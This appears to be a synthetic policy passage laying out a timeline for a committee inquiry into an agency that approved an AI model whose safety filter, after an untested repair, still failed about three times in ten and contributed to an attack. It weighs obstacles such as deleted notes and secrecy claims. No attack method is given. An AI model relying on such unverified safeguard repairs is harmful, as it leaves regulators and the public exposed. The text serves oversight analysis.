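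| Step | What happens | How someone could block it |
|---|---|---|
| June: report | The developer reports the attack to the agency and the committee within 72 hours | The developer denies that its model made a material difference |
| June: start | The report triggers an inquiry, and the committee orders everyone to preserve evidence | The committee has too many empty seats to act |
| July: files | The committee reads the tester's advice and the notes of the meeting | Managers deleted the advice or kept no notes |
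| August: rerun | Staff test the sealed copy, and the filter still fails about three times in ten | The developer kept only a later version |
| September: second decision | Five outside experts read the March file without names, and four would have delayed approval | The experts recognise the developer and hope to work for it |
| October: wider check | The committee finds three other approvals that relied on untested repairs | The law limits the inquiry to the accident |
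| November: publication | The committee publishes its findings and puts the attack method in a secret annex | Security officials classify the main findings |
| January: response | The agency agrees to retest repairs but refuses to publish its meeting notes, and gives reasons | The agency accepts the advice in general terms and changes nothing |

The committee could fairly name the agency as a contributing cause, because the danger was visible in March and managers had been warned in writing. It could not yet call this capture, because the developer may have believed that its repair worked and the managers may have had no testers free to check. The three other approvals suggest a habit that favours developers, but only the developers' records could show whether they had encouraged it.

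Some of these obstacles would only delay the inquiry, because a court can overrule an excessive claim of secrecy and Congress can fill an empty seat. But nobody can recover a deleted draft or test a model version that no longer exists, so the law should severely punish anyone who destroys either. The committee should also warn the agency in August, as soon as the rerun fails, because by November officials might have approved several more models based on untested repairs.
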